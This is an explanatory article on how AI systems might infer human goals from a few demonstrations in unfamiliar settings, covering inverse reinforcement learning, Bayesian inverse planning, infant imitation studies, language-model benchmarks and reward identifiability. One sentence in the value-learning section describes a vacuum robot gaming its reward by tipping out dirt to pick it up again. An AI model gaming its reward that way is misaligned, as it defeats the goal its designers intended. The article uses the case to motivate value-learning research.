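# Whether AI models can infer human goals from a few demonstrations in unfamiliar settings

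## Goals, demonstrations and unfamiliar settings

Goal inference means working out what someone is trying to achieve by watching what they do. People do it constantly, mostly without noticing. Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) want machines to do it too. This is hard because a useful assistant must infer the goal from only a few examples of behaviour, then act in a setting that looks or works differently from the one where it saw them.

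Suppose a helper watches a woman rinse an apple and then slice it, and the next morning sees her do the same with two pears. Later, in another kitchen with a bowl of plums on the counter, she asks the helper for some fruit. Most people would rinse the plums first. *Inferring the Unspoken* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tests AI models on cases like this. For each question, the model gets three recorded episodes of a person's behaviour, then a new scene and a vague instruction. One of the habits it has to discover is "wash fruits before cutting".

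### The pieces, in symbols

A demonstration is a recorded sequence of the situations someone was in and the actions they took, written as (s₀, a₀), (s₁, a₁), and so on. "Few-shot" means using about one to ten demonstrations, with no large dataset for the task. The goal is the outcome the person wants, or a condition on how they reach it. In the kitchen example, the goal is sliced fruit that was clean before it was cut.

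The usual way to make this precise is the Markov decision process (MDP), a model of choice that unfolds step by step. Arora and Doshi (2018), in *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build it from five parts:

- S, the set of possible situations, or states.
- A, the set of actions.
- T(s′ | s, a), the probability that action a in situation s leads to situation s′. These probabilities are the dynamics of the environment.
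- R(s, a), the reward function, a number for how good it is for the person to take action a in situation s.
- γ, a discount factor between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

A policy, π(a | s), gives the probability of each action in each situation. The best policy is the one with the highest expected value of R(s₀, a₀) + γR(s₁, a₁) + γ²R(s₂, a₂) + …. Reinforcement learning starts from R and looks for a good policy. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) starts from demonstrations, assumes that the demonstrator is pursuing some reward, and looks for an R that explains the demonstrations.

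Some made-up numbers show why the direction matters. Suppose slicing clean fruit is worth 10 points, slicing dirty fruit is worth nothing, every action subtracts 1 point, and the task is short enough to ignore γ. With a dirty apple, rinsing and then slicing scores 10 − 2 = 8, while slicing straight away scores −1, so she rinses first. If the plums in the second kitchen come out of a sealed bag, already clean, slicing straight away scores 9 and rinsing first scores 8, so the best behaviour has changed although the reward function has not. If the plums are dirty but the tap works by a foot pedal, the dynamics have changed and a policy of turning the handle produces no water, but clean slices are still worth 10.

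Arora and Doshi credit Russell (1998), in *Learning Agents for Uncertain Environments (Extended Abstract)*, with the general point that a reward function carries over to a changed environment better than a policy does, because even a slight change in the dynamics can make the policy useless. This advantage depends on having the right reward function. If the woman rinses because she likes the ritual, the sealed bag makes no difference to her, and a helper who skips the rinsing has inferred the wrong goal.

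### Inference, imitation, prediction and instruction

A helper that has inferred the goal and one that has only memorized the movements behave alike in the first kitchen but differently in the second.

A robot that only copies movements will reach for where an object used to be, and some robot models do this. LIBERO is a popular set of simulated household tasks for robot models that take in camera images and a written instruction, and many models succeed on more than 90% of it. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *LIBERO-PRO* that its test tasks are nearly the same as its training tasks, and they tested models on changed scenes. When they replaced the bottle of salad dressing with a can of alphabet soup, the arm picked up the soup. When they removed the bottle, the gripper closed on air where the bottle normally stood. The instruction "xxx" produced nearly the same movements as the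 real one. OpenVLA and pi0 fell to zero success once the object had moved by more than 0.2 units, while the stronger pi0.5 still had some success until about 0.4.

These models did not have to infer a goal, since they had many training demonstrations and an instruction in words. The results still show that scores can mislead, because replaying a trajectory earns full marks wherever the test resembles the training. *RageVLA* (2026) finds the same weakness in LIBERO-PRO's overall average, which includes tests that change only an object's appearance or the instruction's wording. Replay still works on those tests because the layout and the task stay the same. The paper's own robot policy takes object positions as an input, and it degrades far more slowly than pi0.5 as objects move. Better perception therefore fixes much of the reaching problem, but it does not give the robot a way to infer what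 a person wants.

Predicting the next action is a more flexible kind of imitation than replay, because the prediction depends on the current situation. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) describes its simplest form, behaviour cloning, which picks the policy π that makes the demonstrated actions most probable by maximising the average of log π(a | s) over the recorded state-action pairs. But demonstrations from two mornings with apples and pears put no constraint on what π should be for a plum beside a foot pedal. Predicting what someone will do also differs from helping them. If the woman forgets to rinse one time in five, a good prediction includes that mistake, which a good helper would not repeat.

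A model can fill the gap with other data, so its correct predictions are easy to mistake for inference from the demonstrations. If its training text contains thousands of recipes, it may well put "rinse" first because recipes do, whatever this woman did. Xu and colleagues measured the effect by withholding the demonstrations. They gave OpenAI's GPT-5.5 written action logs instead of video and asked it to name the person's preference. For rules about how to handle or store things, it was right 92% of the time with three demonstrations and 82% with none. For rules about the order of tasks, it was right 78% of the time with three and 19% with none. The handling and storage score therefore comes mostly from common sense about kitchens, while the task order score is much better evidence that the model used what it had seen.

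A helper can follow the instruction "Prepare some fruit" literally and still serve unrinsed slices. Every language model in the same study met the literal instruction more than 95% of the time, but the plans still differed considerably from what the person would have wanted. In the fruit episodes, for example, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro often skipped the rinsing and started cutting. The study measured the difference by edit distance, the number of steps that must be inserted, deleted or replaced to make a plan match the correct one. Correct plans averaged about 16 steps for the handling and storage rules and 36 for the ordering rules. Gemini, watching video, was off by 16.6 steps when it planned directly from the demonstrations, 8.4 when it first wrote down the preference it had inferred, and 5.2 when the researchers told it the preference. Since writing down the inferred preference reduced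 the error with the same model and videos, part of what looks like a failure to infer the preference is a failure to use it.

Instructions sometimes have little effect on robot models that are meant to follow them. *LIBERO-Plus* (2025) kept the scene the same but changed the target object named in the instruction, and the models continued with the original task.

A helper that infers that the goal is clean plums looks for anything that will clean them, such as a pedal or a bowl of water, and skips the step if they are already clean. It treats each action as evidence of a goal, weighted roughly by how much more likely someone with that goal is to take the action than someone without it.

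Psychologists have tested whether infants infer goals from demonstrations. In a study by Gergely, Bekkering and Király, described in *What's Special about Human Imitation?*, 14-month-olds watched an adult switch on a light panel with her forehead. If her hands lay free on the table, the infants copied the head touch. If she was holding a cloth around her upper body, they used their own hands, as though they understood that she had no choice. *Rethinking 'Rational Imitation' in 14-Month-Old Infants* reports a replication of this contrast, with 10 of 14 infants copying the head touch when her hands were free and 4 of 14 when they were occupied. When a familiarisation phase was added to the occupied-hands version, 11 of 15 copied the head touch, although her hands were just as busy. That fits a simpler explanation, that the odd sight of the cloth had distracted the infants. The same problem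 arises with AI models, because a response that fits goal inference may have a simpler cause, and only a further change to the scene will show which it was.

### Goal, preference, intention, value

The words "goal" and "preference" overlap in ordinary speech. A goal is the purpose of a particular stretch of behaviour. A preference is a ranking of different ways of doing a task, such as storing eggs in the fridge or in the pantry, and it varies from person to person.

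*Unwilling or unable?*, a study of how dogs react to human intentions, follows earlier work in defining an intention as a plan of action for reaching a goal. A woman who reaches for the tap when the water is off intends to get water but gets none. Failed attempts like this are useful to researchers because an observer who sees a success may be responding only to the result.

A value is broader and more lasting than a goal, and gives a person reasons for many goals at once: concern for her family's health might explain the rinsing, the cooking and a good deal else. (Reinforcement learning has a separate technical sense of the word, the total reward that an agent can expect from a situation onward.)

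### Five kinds of novelty

A setting can be unfamiliar in several ways, and a system that copes with one may fail at another. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) offers a way to sort them. It adds to the Markov decision process (MDP) a context that stays fixed within an episode but can change between episodes. The context may alter the starting situation, the dynamics, what the agent observes, or the reward. For a self-driving car, a new city changes the starting situations, a different road surface changes the dynamics, fog changes the observations, and another destination changes the reward. The first four kinds of novelty below follow this division, and the fifth can involve more than one of these changes.

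| Kind of novelty | What differs from the demonstrations or the training data | In the second kitchen |
|---|---|---|
| New layout or objects | Where things are, or which things there are | Plums instead of pears; the sink is by the door |
| New dynamics | What actions bring about | The tap runs only while someone holds down a pedal |
| New names or surface form | How the scene looks or reads, while everything works as before | The action log calls the tap "object 14" |
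| New kind of goal | The type of thing that the person is after | She sorts the fruit by colour and eats none of it |
| New person | Whose goal it is | Her brother peels everything and never rinses |

A new person can have a different reward, different abilities and different habits of choosing, all at once. The classic test of whether a child recognizes a different reward is Repacholi and Gopnik's task with broccoli and crackers, which *The Early Social Cognition Inventory (ESCI)* includes. The experimenter tastes the food the child likes and says "Eww!", tastes the other and says "Yum!", then holds out a hand between the plates and asks for some. To pass, the child has to hand over the food the experimenter liked, even though the child doesn't care for it. Earlier studies found that children pass at about 18 months. A helper would fail a version of this task if it rinsed a brother's fruit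 because his sister likes hers rinsed.

Most tests vary the layout and objects, and the results depend on the form of the evidence. Xu and colleagues tested models in the same room as the demonstrations and in a room that had only the person's preference in common with it. On ordering rules, GPT-5.5, reading logs, fell from 87% in the same room to 78% in the new one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro, watching video, fell from 68% to 52%. Some of what Gemini had learned was evidently specific to the original room. A small drop isn't enough to show that a model generalises well. *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that a policy that acts at random is likely to show no drop at all, so performance in the new setting has to be reported along with the drop.

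### Why value learning comes into it

Alignment is the project of getting AI systems to do what people want. In one approach, value learning, the system learns what people want, so its designers don't try to write it all down. Written goals easily go wrong. For example, a vacuum robot rewarded for each bit of dirt it picks up does best by tipping the dirt out and picking it up again. Behaviour seems to be a richer source of information about what people want, but any one person demonstrates any one preference only a few times, and a capable system will act in situations that nobody has demonstrated. Value learning may therefore need systems that can infer goals from scarce evidence and still do so correctly when the setting changes.

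### From Russell's question to language models

Economists were working on how to infer preferences from sequences of choices before computer scientists named the problem inverse reinforcement learning. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) describes how econometricians, including Rust in a 1987 paper, independently arrived at much the same mathematics. One of its examples applies this inference to a new setting. Denmark has long taxed new cars very heavily, and the tax has varied so little that researchers could not tell from past records what a lower tax would do. Gillingham and colleagues therefore estimated car owners' preferences and simulated their behaviour under other tax rates.

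In computer science, the starting point is Russell's three-page abstract for a learning theory conference in July 1998. By Arora and Doshi's account, he had in mind computational models of human and animal behaviour, where the reward is hard to specify by hand. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, gave the first algorithms. Two of the three need to know the whole policy, and the third works from a finite set of observed trajectories. They also found that a large set of reward functions makes a given policy optimal, including the one that is zero everywhere, under which all behaviour is equally good. This difficulty has occupied the field since. To deal with it, they chose a reward function under which the observed policy outperforms the alternatives by as much as possible. They rightly called this a heuristic, because people's actual rewards may not have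 that property.

The algorithm in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) may never recover the expert's reward function, but it finds a policy that performs nearly as well as the expert when measured by that unknown function. This is enough for many purposes. Arora and Doshi describe a well-known application in which IRL learned a helicopter pilot's preferences over 24 features of flight, and reinforcement learning then used them to teach a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Matching the expert's performance is less reassuring for a helper in a new kitchen, where two reward functions that agreed completely in the old kitchen may differ.

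Later work mostly used more data, moving further from few-shot inference. Researchers inferred taxi drivers' route preferences from over 100,000 miles of GPS traces in Pittsburgh. The largest published application that Rawat and Rust know of is at Google Maps, where a reward function with 360 million parameters, fitted to 110 million trips, improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

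The problem returned with language models in two forms, the first of which concerns their own training. Sun and van der Schaar treat text generation as a Markov decision process in which the situation is the text so far, the action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the dynamics append that token to the text. Only the reward is unknown, because no formula scores how helpful an answer is, so developers fit a reward model to human data such as people's choices between two answers. This is inverse reinforcement learning in a broad sense, and it again needs a lot of data.

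In the second form, the language model is the observer. Xu and colleagues' model reads or watches three episodes, writes down a rule, such as that the user goes to the sink before picking up the knife, and then plans using that rule. They do not fit a reward function. The designers of the helicopter system had to choose its 24 features in advance, whereas a language model's candidate rules come from pretraining and nobody has listed them.

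## How an action counts as evidence for a goal

Whether a designer lists the candidate goals or a language model supplies them, an observer still has to decide how far a given action favours one candidate over another. The usual tool is Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory for revising a belief when evidence comes in. For goals it reads

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(actions | goal) × P(goal)

P(goal) is the prior, the probability the observer assigns to a goal before seeing any behaviour. P(actions | goal) is the likelihood, how probable the observed actions would be if the person had that goal. P(goal | actions) is the posterior, the goal's revised probability given those actions. The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the observer works out the right-hand side for each candidate goal, then scales the results so they add up to 1. All three terms also depend on the surroundings, because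 walking north is informative in an open field but not in a passage with one exit.

The likelihood takes the most work to compute, because the observer needs a model of how someone with a given goal would plan and has to apply it to every candidate goal before comparing the results with what the person did. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) compares this with vision. Planning turns a goal into actions and inverse planning recovers the goal from them, just as computer graphics turns a scene into an image and vision recovers the scene from the image.

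The simplest planning model has people always take the best available action. It fails the first time someone steps the wrong way, because that step has probability zero under the true goal, and no later evidence can bring the goal back. Most researchers therefore use a softer rule:

P(a | s, goal) ∝ exp(βQ(s, a))

Here a is an action and s is the situation the person takes it in. Q(s, a) is the total reward she can expect if she takes a now and does as well as possible afterwards, so each goal has its own Q. exp raises e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets. β measures how reliably she picks the better action. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows the best action's probability approaches 1. If one action's Q is one unit higher than another's, she is e^β times as likely to take it. This assumption is called Boltzmann rationality, after the physicist Ludwig Boltzmann, whose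 formula for the energies of particles has the same form.

### A cup, a book and a corridor

A person stands in a corridor with a cup three steps to her left and a book three steps to her right. She wants one of them, each step lowers her utility by 1, and β = 1. She takes one step to the right.

If she wants the book, a step right leaves two more to go, for a total of three, so Q = −3. A step left leaves four more, for a total of five, so Q = −5. The probability of a step right is then e⁻³ / (e⁻³ + e⁻⁵), or about 0.88. If she wants the cup, the two Q values are swapped, and the probability of a step right is about 0.12. The ratio of the two probabilities is e² ≈ 7.4, so a single step right multiplies the odds that she wants the book by 7.4. A second step right multiplies them by 7.4 again, because the Q values for the two directions still differ by 2.

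| Prior odds, book to cup | β | Probability of the book after one step | After two steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 1 | 1 | 88% | 98% |
| 1 to 9 | 1 | 45% | 86% |
| 1 to 1 | 0.2 | 60% | 69% |

In the second row, the observer starts nearly sure of the cup, perhaps because this person drinks tea at this hour every day. It takes two steps to overturn that belief. In the third row, the person wanders more, so each step carries less information. For n steps to the right, the log odds equal the log prior odds plus 2βn, so offsetting a strong prior takes a fixed number of steps, and that number is higher for a less reliable person. Finding a good prior is a separate problem.

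If the cup and the book both stood at the right-hand end, a step right would be equally likely under either goal. The ratio would be 1, and the observer could watch her walk the whole corridor without learning anything about which one she wanted. Observing more behaviour helps only if the candidate goals would lead to different actions.

The observer can also use the posterior to predict what she will do in a new room. He works out how likely she is to take each action under each goal, then averages the answers, weighting each by that goal's posterior probability. Suppose he gives the book 88% after one step, and the next day she is in a corridor with the two objects swapped. The probability that she goes left is then 0.88 × 0.88 + 0.12 × 0.12, or about 79%, so an imitator that had learned "go right" would be wrong most of the time. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum used a model of this kind in *Bayesian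 models of human action understanding* (2005) to predict how an agent acts when the constraints around it change.

### Why the exponential

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus (2026) present two different arguments that lead to the same formula. In the first, which comes from economics, the person always picks what is best for her, but she responds to influences that the observer can't see, such as a draught on one side of the corridor. If these influences are independent across actions and moments and follow a Gumbel distribution (a lopsided bell curve), her choices follow the exponential rule exactly. Rawat and Rust explain that she looks random only because the observer sees just part of her situation. In the second argument, she maximises reward plus a bonus for entropy, a measure of how evenly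 she spreads her choices.

Neither argument is an empirical finding about people, and the assumption that the steps are independent is doubtful. If a draught on the left made her turn right, it was probably still there at the second step. The two steps then share a cause, so an observer who multiplies the odds by 7.4 twice and arrives at 98% is overconfident.

Researchers also can't separate β from the size of the rewards by observing behaviour, as van der Laan and colleagues note. A careless walker with β = 0.2 and a reward of −1 per step has the same choice probabilities as a careful walker with β = 1 and a reward of −0.2 per step. Researchers usually fix one of the two by convention. That does no harm when ranking one person's goals, but it makes it risky to infer how strongly someone wants something from how directly she pursues it.

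### From a list of goals to a reward function

The corridor has two candidate goals. A reward function can assign any number to every situation, so the candidates form a continuous space with as many dimensions as there are situations. In 2007 Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, applied Bayes' rule to that space. In their model, the probability of a reward function R given the demonstrations is proportional to

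exp(α × the sum of Q*(s, a, R) over all observed pairs) × P(R)

α does the job of β, and Q* is the value of an action when the person acts optimally for R from then on. The method needs only some observed situations and actions, and it tolerates an expert who makes mistakes. The result is a probability distribution over reward functions. The paper illustrates the need for one with a small problem in which three quite different rewards, each favouring a different situation, are all reasonable explanations of the same behaviour.

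The prior P(R) can express what the observer knows about the kind of task. Ramachandran and Amir suggest a uniform prior for an observer who knows nothing, a prior concentrated near zero for tasks in which most situations hardly matter, and a prior with peaks at both extremes for planning tasks, where a few situations are goals and the rest are worth little. They also show that Ng and Russell's algorithm, which appears to use no prior, is a special case. When the expert is optimal and the observer knows the whole policy, the algorithm returns the single most probable reward under a Laplacian prior, which is concentrated near zero.

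The algorithm samples reward functions because there are infinitely many, too many to add up their probabilities. It starts from a random reward function and proposes a small change to one of its numbers. It accepts or rejects the change based on the ratio of the new function's posterior probability to the old one's, then repeats. Over many rounds, the reward functions it visits approximate the posterior. The algorithm saves time by keeping the current best policy and updating it only when a change makes some other action better.

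Ramachandran and Amir prove that when a helper has a probability distribution over reward functions, the policy with the smallest expected loss is the one that is optimal for their average. Suppose that fetching the right object from the corridor is worth 1 and fetching the wrong one is worth 0. Bringing both is worth 0.9 whichever she wants, because it takes longer. If the probability that she wants the book is 88%, bringing it alone is worth 0.88 on average, so the helper should bring both. At 98%, it should bring only the book. A helper that considered only the most probable goal would bring the book alone in both cases.

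All the tests were simulated. On random problems with 10 to 1,000 situations, the method recovered rewards and policies more accurately than Ng and Russell's algorithm, using trajectories from two imperfect artificial agents. In a set of adventure games, a prior under which neighbouring situations have related rewards did better than uninformed priors. The paper leaves open how well an inferred reward works if the learner's actions have different effects from the expert's, as with the foot-pedal tap.

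Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, changed the unit of comparison from the single action to the whole path. They describe each path ζ by a list of features f(ζ), such as miles of motorway and number of left turns, and give it the probability

P(ζ | θ) = exp(θ · f(ζ)) / Z(θ)

where θ holds one weight per feature, θ · f(ζ) is the path's total reward, and Z(θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Many distributions over paths would have the same average features as the demonstrations. The principle of maximum entropy selects the most evenly spread of them, which adds no preference that the data don't call for, and the exponential formula follows from that choice.

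The path formula differs from the action-based rule where roads fork. Suppose there are three equally good routes from A to B, and two of them share their first stretch. A driver choosing action by action has two equally good options at the first fork and takes each half the time, then splits again on the shared stretch. The separate route gets 50% and the other two get 25% each, though the driver has no reason to prefer any of them. The path formula gives each route a third. A step-by-step rule gives the same result if Q* is replaced with the "soft" value that van der Laan and colleagues describe, which makes a fork with two good continuations worth more than a road with one. An observer using the plain action rule would mistake an effect of the road layout for a preference.

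In practice the gain was modest. Ziebart and colleagues fitted the weights to a fifth of the usable trips in their Pittsburgh taxi data and predicted the rest. Their model's most likely route matched 78.8% of the distance drivers covered, compared with 77.3% for the action-based model and 72.4% for choosing the fastest route. The path formula is also only approximate when actions have uncertain results, because it assumes that chance has a limited effect on behaviour.

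Their use of Bayes' rule to infer an unknown destination comes closer to the few-shot problem. For a driver who has gone from A to B, the probability of each destination is proportional to its prior times a ratio. The numerator sums exp(reward) over all routes from B to the destination, and the denominator sums it over all routes from A to the destination. The ratio is high for places the driver has been approaching efficiently. In one example, a taxi heads west, which nearly rules out three destinations in the east. Two western destinations remain, and their relative probabilities depend mainly on how often drivers go to each. One unfinished trip is enough for this inference because drivers' road preferences had already been estimated from well over a thousand earlier trips, so only this driver's destination was unknown.

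### How closely human judgments follow the rule

Baker and colleagues tested inverse planning on people in a two-dimensional version of the corridor. Sixteen participants watched a dot move across a 17-by-9 grid with three marked goals and a wall in the way. The instructions described the dot as an intelligent alien heading for one of the goals. Each of the 99 animations stopped partway, and the participants rated how likely each goal was. As in the corridor example, the models used a penalty for each step and a β for reliability.

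In some clips the wall was solid, and in others it had a gap. When the wall was solid, going around it was about the shortest way to both A and B, and people rated the two about equally likely to be the dot's goal. When there was a gap, people rated B less likely after seeing the dot make the same movements, because a dot heading for B would have taken the short cut through the gap.

The researchers compared three goal priors and one rule of thumb. In a second experiment, 16 people saw a longer path and judged what the alien's goal had been at an earlier point. In a third, 23 people saw one to four complete paths and predicted the route from a new starting point. The numbers are correlations with average human ratings, corrected for overfitting.

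| What the model assumes | Current goal | Earlier goal | New starting point |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that may change on the way | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| A fixed goal, perhaps with a stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Rule of thumb: the goal is whatever the dot last moved towards | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

In the first experiment, the rule of thumb predicts people's ratings almost as well as the best planning model. The last step reveals the goal in most clips, so a high correlation there is weak evidence that people invert a planning model. Better evidence comes from the clips in which the last few steps fitted A and B equally well but the dot had earlier gone around a wall with a gap in it. People and the planning models both rated A nearly twice as likely as B, while the rule of thumb rated them about equally likely.

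The third experiment is a small case of few-shot inference in a new situation. Participants judged whether a dot that detoured through the same square on its way to the goal meant to visit that square. They were more inclined to think so when the detour was long and when paths from different starting points passed through the same place. Both effects follow from Bayes' rule. A planned stop has a low prior because it is a more complicated goal, but it makes the detour likely. In the corridor example, with β = 1, each step away from the final goal favours a planned stop by a factor of 7.4. One such step can't overcome a prior of 100 to 1 against a stop, but three can, because together they favour a stop by about 400 to 1.

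In the first experiment, the fixed-goal model fitted best with a low β of 0.5, against 2.0 for the model with changing goals, because it could explain a detour only as noise. An observer who considers too few goals will tend to conclude that the person is careless.

These results support the rule when it is combined with the right prior, but they don't show that the rule alone predicts human judgments. No single prior performed best in all three experiments, and the best β ranged from 0.5 to 5. The participants, all from a pool at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, also knew in advance that the dot had a goal and, in the first two experiments, what the possible goals were.

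### Plans that fail

Boltzmann rationality allows for slips but still assumes that the person knows the value of every action. That assumption fails when someone makes a plan that can't work. *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) uses a maze with locked doors, single-use keys and three coloured gems. In one run, the agent uses its first key on the nearest door on the way to the blue gem, without seeing that it should have collected two other keys first, and so puts the gem out of reach. A perfect planner who wanted the blue gem would hardly ever do this, so a Boltzmann observer with a high β treats the move as evidence that the agent's goal is not the blue gem. A human observer takes it as a sign that the agent wants the blue gem but has not thought ahead.

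Zhi-Xuan and colleagues put the randomness into the planning. Their model agent randomly draws a search budget, which limits how many situations it examines, then searches towards its goal and follows the partial plan to the most promising situation it found. When the plan runs out or something unexpected happens, it plans again. A small budget produces short-sighted plans, some of which fail.

The observer, an algorithm called Sequential Inverse Plan Search (SIPS), uses this model to infer goals from actions. It keeps a collection of hypotheses, each with a goal and a partial plan. With each new observation, it extends the plans that are too short and gives more weight to the hypotheses that predicted what happened. It can also drop poor hypotheses, reconsider goals it dropped too early, and replan from the point where a hypothesis went wrong. Because it plans only as far as the person has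 acted, it doesn't need a complete policy for each goal in advance. In the gem maze it took 3.3 seconds to start, compared with 3,326 seconds for standard Bayesian IRL.

That standard method never converged in the maze, so its chance-level accuracy doesn't test the Boltzmann assumption. A fairer comparison is with the "oracle" version, which was given the trajectories in advance and concentrated its computation on them. A quarter of the way through a trajectory, SIPS ranked the right gem first 74% of the time, compared with 44% for the oracle. By three-quarters of the way, SIPS was still at 74% and the oracle had reached 80%. The advantage of SIPS is therefore mostly early in the trajectory, when a helper would want it.

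Eight people also judged ten trajectories, six of them roundabout or failed, in what amounts to a pilot study. SIPS correlated with the average human judgment at 0.89, compared with 0.51 for the oracle. In one trajectory, the agent took a key and seemed to be after the yellow gem, then turned back for a second key. People switched to the blue gem and so did SIPS, but the oracle still favored yellow because random action noise makes undoing a move fairly likely anyway. On trajectories produced by five people, SIPS identified the goal in 79% of cases in the maze and 73% in a block-stacking task, so it does not depend on the person planning exactly as the model does.

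Modeling a limited search budget accounts for one source of failure, but systematic errors, such as a false belief about which key fits which door, need a different model. SIPS also chose from lists of 3 to 20 final goals, whereas people's goals don't come from a fixed list. *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples* (2024) addresses open-ended goals by proposing candidates from the bottom up and filtering them from the top down with Bayes' rule.

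Children appear to understand failed attempts early. In *Understanding the Intentions of Others*, Meltzoff (1995) showed 18-month-olds an adult trying and failing to do something with an object, but never the completed act. In one case, which Macmillan's *Imitating intentions* illustrates, the adult tried to pull the ends off a dumbbell. The children pulled the ends off, so they were copying neither the adult's movements, which let the ends slip, nor the outcome, which left the dumbbell whole.

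Children may pull apart a dumbbell with removable ends regardless of who has handled it, so Meltzoff included comparison groups that saw either the full act or a control demonstration. A second experiment replaced the adult with an inanimate device, and the children did not imitate it. This fits the idea that they attributed a goal only to the person. It is not decisive, because replacing a person with a machine also changes other things that matter to a toddler, including how closely the child watches and how willing the child is to join in.

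### Actions that the person had no choice about

In the light-panel study, whether the adult's hands were free or busy plays the same role as the gap in Baker's wall. Gergely, Bekkering and Király (2002), in *Rational imitation in preverbal infants*, gave the infants the light a week after the demonstration. About 70% of the 13 infants who had seen free hands copied the head touch, according to the Max Planck Society's *Young infant imitation not guided by rational thinking*. Science News' *Infants emerge as picky imitators* reported that only three of the 14 who had seen her hands holding a blanket copied it.

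Bayes' rule can explain this pattern. Suppose the two possible goals are "light on, by any means" and "light on, using the head". Someone with the second goal might use her head 90% of the time, whether or not her hands are free. Someone with the first goal might use her head 10% of the time when her hands are free and 90% of the time when they are full. If her hands are free, the head touch favours the second goal by 9 to 1. If they are full, the ratio is 1 to 1, so the head touch doesn't indicate which goal she has, and an infant has no reason to copy it instead of using a hand.

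Gergely and colleagues read the infants' choices in roughly this way, as judgements about whether the action was rational. But Beisert, Zmyj and colleagues report in *Rethinking ‘Rational Imitation’ in 14-Month-Old Infants* that infants start copying the action once they are used to the blanket. This counts against the rational account, which gives infants no reason to change, and supports the explanation that the blanket distracted them.

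This weakens the blanket version of the experiment more than the general idea. Twelve-month-olds showed the same selectivity in a later task, in which a barrier either did or did not force the adult to use an unusual action. A barrier may also distract infants, though it is less strange than a woman wrapped in a blanket. The adult judgments in Baker's mazes are better evidence for inverse planning because the models had to predict graded ratings on dozens of clips, whereas a single difference between two groups of infants could have many explanations.

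## Why several goals can fit the same demonstrations

Every morning a woman leaves her office and takes one of two corridors. The left one is lit and leads to the kitchen, and the right one is dark and leads to a store room. She always goes left, perhaps because she wants the kitchen or perhaps because she likes walking where it is light. Both goals make the left turn equally likely, so we couldn't tell them apart even after watching her for a thousand mornings. Then her firm moves to a building where the lit corridor leads to the store room and the dark one to the kitchen. If she fairly reliably picks the corridor that fits her goal, we could tell which goal she had by watching her there for a morning or two.

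A goal, represented as a reward function, is identifiable from a given kind of behaviour if an unlimited amount of that behaviour would rule out every other reward function. If several reward functions would still fit, Skalse and Abate (2024) call the reward partially identifiable in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

An observer may also be uncertain because they have seen too little. If she turns right on the third morning, watching thirty more mornings will show whether that was a slip. Identifiability concerns the doubt that would remain even if the observer knew her complete policy in that building. Most theorems on the subject assume the observer has this knowledge. Their negative results therefore also apply to a few demonstrations, which can't reveal more than the whole policy does. Their positive results are weaker than they look, because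 a few demonstrations may not reveal the whole policy.

### Indifference

The simplest alternative explanation is Ng and Russell's reward of zero everywhere, which means the person doesn't care what happens. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, point out that no series of experiments can rule it out, because an indifferent person may do anything, including behaving exactly like someone who wants to reach the kitchen. An algorithm guaranteed to recognise indifference would therefore mistake some people who do have a goal for indifferent ones.

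This problem depends on assuming that people choose perfectly and break ties however they like. Under the Boltzmann rule, an indifferent person would turn right half the time, so a month of left turns all but rules out indifference. How often a person takes the worse option also indicates how much worse it is for her. Skalse and Abate prove more generally that a Boltzmann chooser's policy reveals how she ranks all policies, at least in the environment where the observer watched her, whereas a perfect chooser's behaviour usually reveals only which policies are best for her.

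### Potential shaping

Many other rewards fit even a Boltzmann chooser. Take any function Φ that gives each situation a number, called its potential, and change the reward to

R′ = R + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where s is the current situation and s′ the next one. This change is called potential shaping. Along any route, the potential of each situation enters once with a plus sign, on arrival, and once with a minus sign, on departure. The discounting makes the two amounts equal, so they cancel. Only −Φ(s₀) is left, the potential of the starting point, and that is the same for every route she could take from there. (The potential at the end of the route must be zero or discount away.) Her ranking of routes stays as it was, and the observer has one free number per situation that behaviour cannot fix.

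Suppose acting in the kitchen is worth 1 to her, everything else is worth 0, γ is 0.9, and the episode ends after one action in whichever room she reaches. Suppose also that the kitchen has a potential of 10 and everything else has a potential of 0. Turning left then earns 0.9 × 10 = 9, and acting in the kitchen earns 1 − 10 = −9. This new reward favors the left turn and penalizes acting in the kitchen, but the total for going left is 9 − 0.9 × 9 = 0.9, the same as under the original reward. A helper that has learned the new reward predicts her actions perfectly until the firm moves.

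| Choice | Total under her true reward | Total under the learned reward |
|---|---|---|
| First building, left to the kitchen | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| First building, right to the store room | 0 | 0 |
| New building, left to the store room | 0 | 9 |
| New building, right to the kitchen | 0.9 | −8.1 |

In the new building the helper heads for the store room. The 9 points belonged to arriving in the kitchen, but the learner stored rewards by situation and action, and in the first building turning left always meant arriving in the kitchen. In general, such a learner adds γ times the average potential of the next situation, using the first environment's transition probabilities T₁. Where the probabilities are T₂, the terms no longer cancel, and each action keeps an error of

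γ Σ [T₁(s′ | s, a) − T₂(s′ | s, a)] Φ(s′)

summed over the possible next situations. Nothing keeps this error small compared with the true reward.

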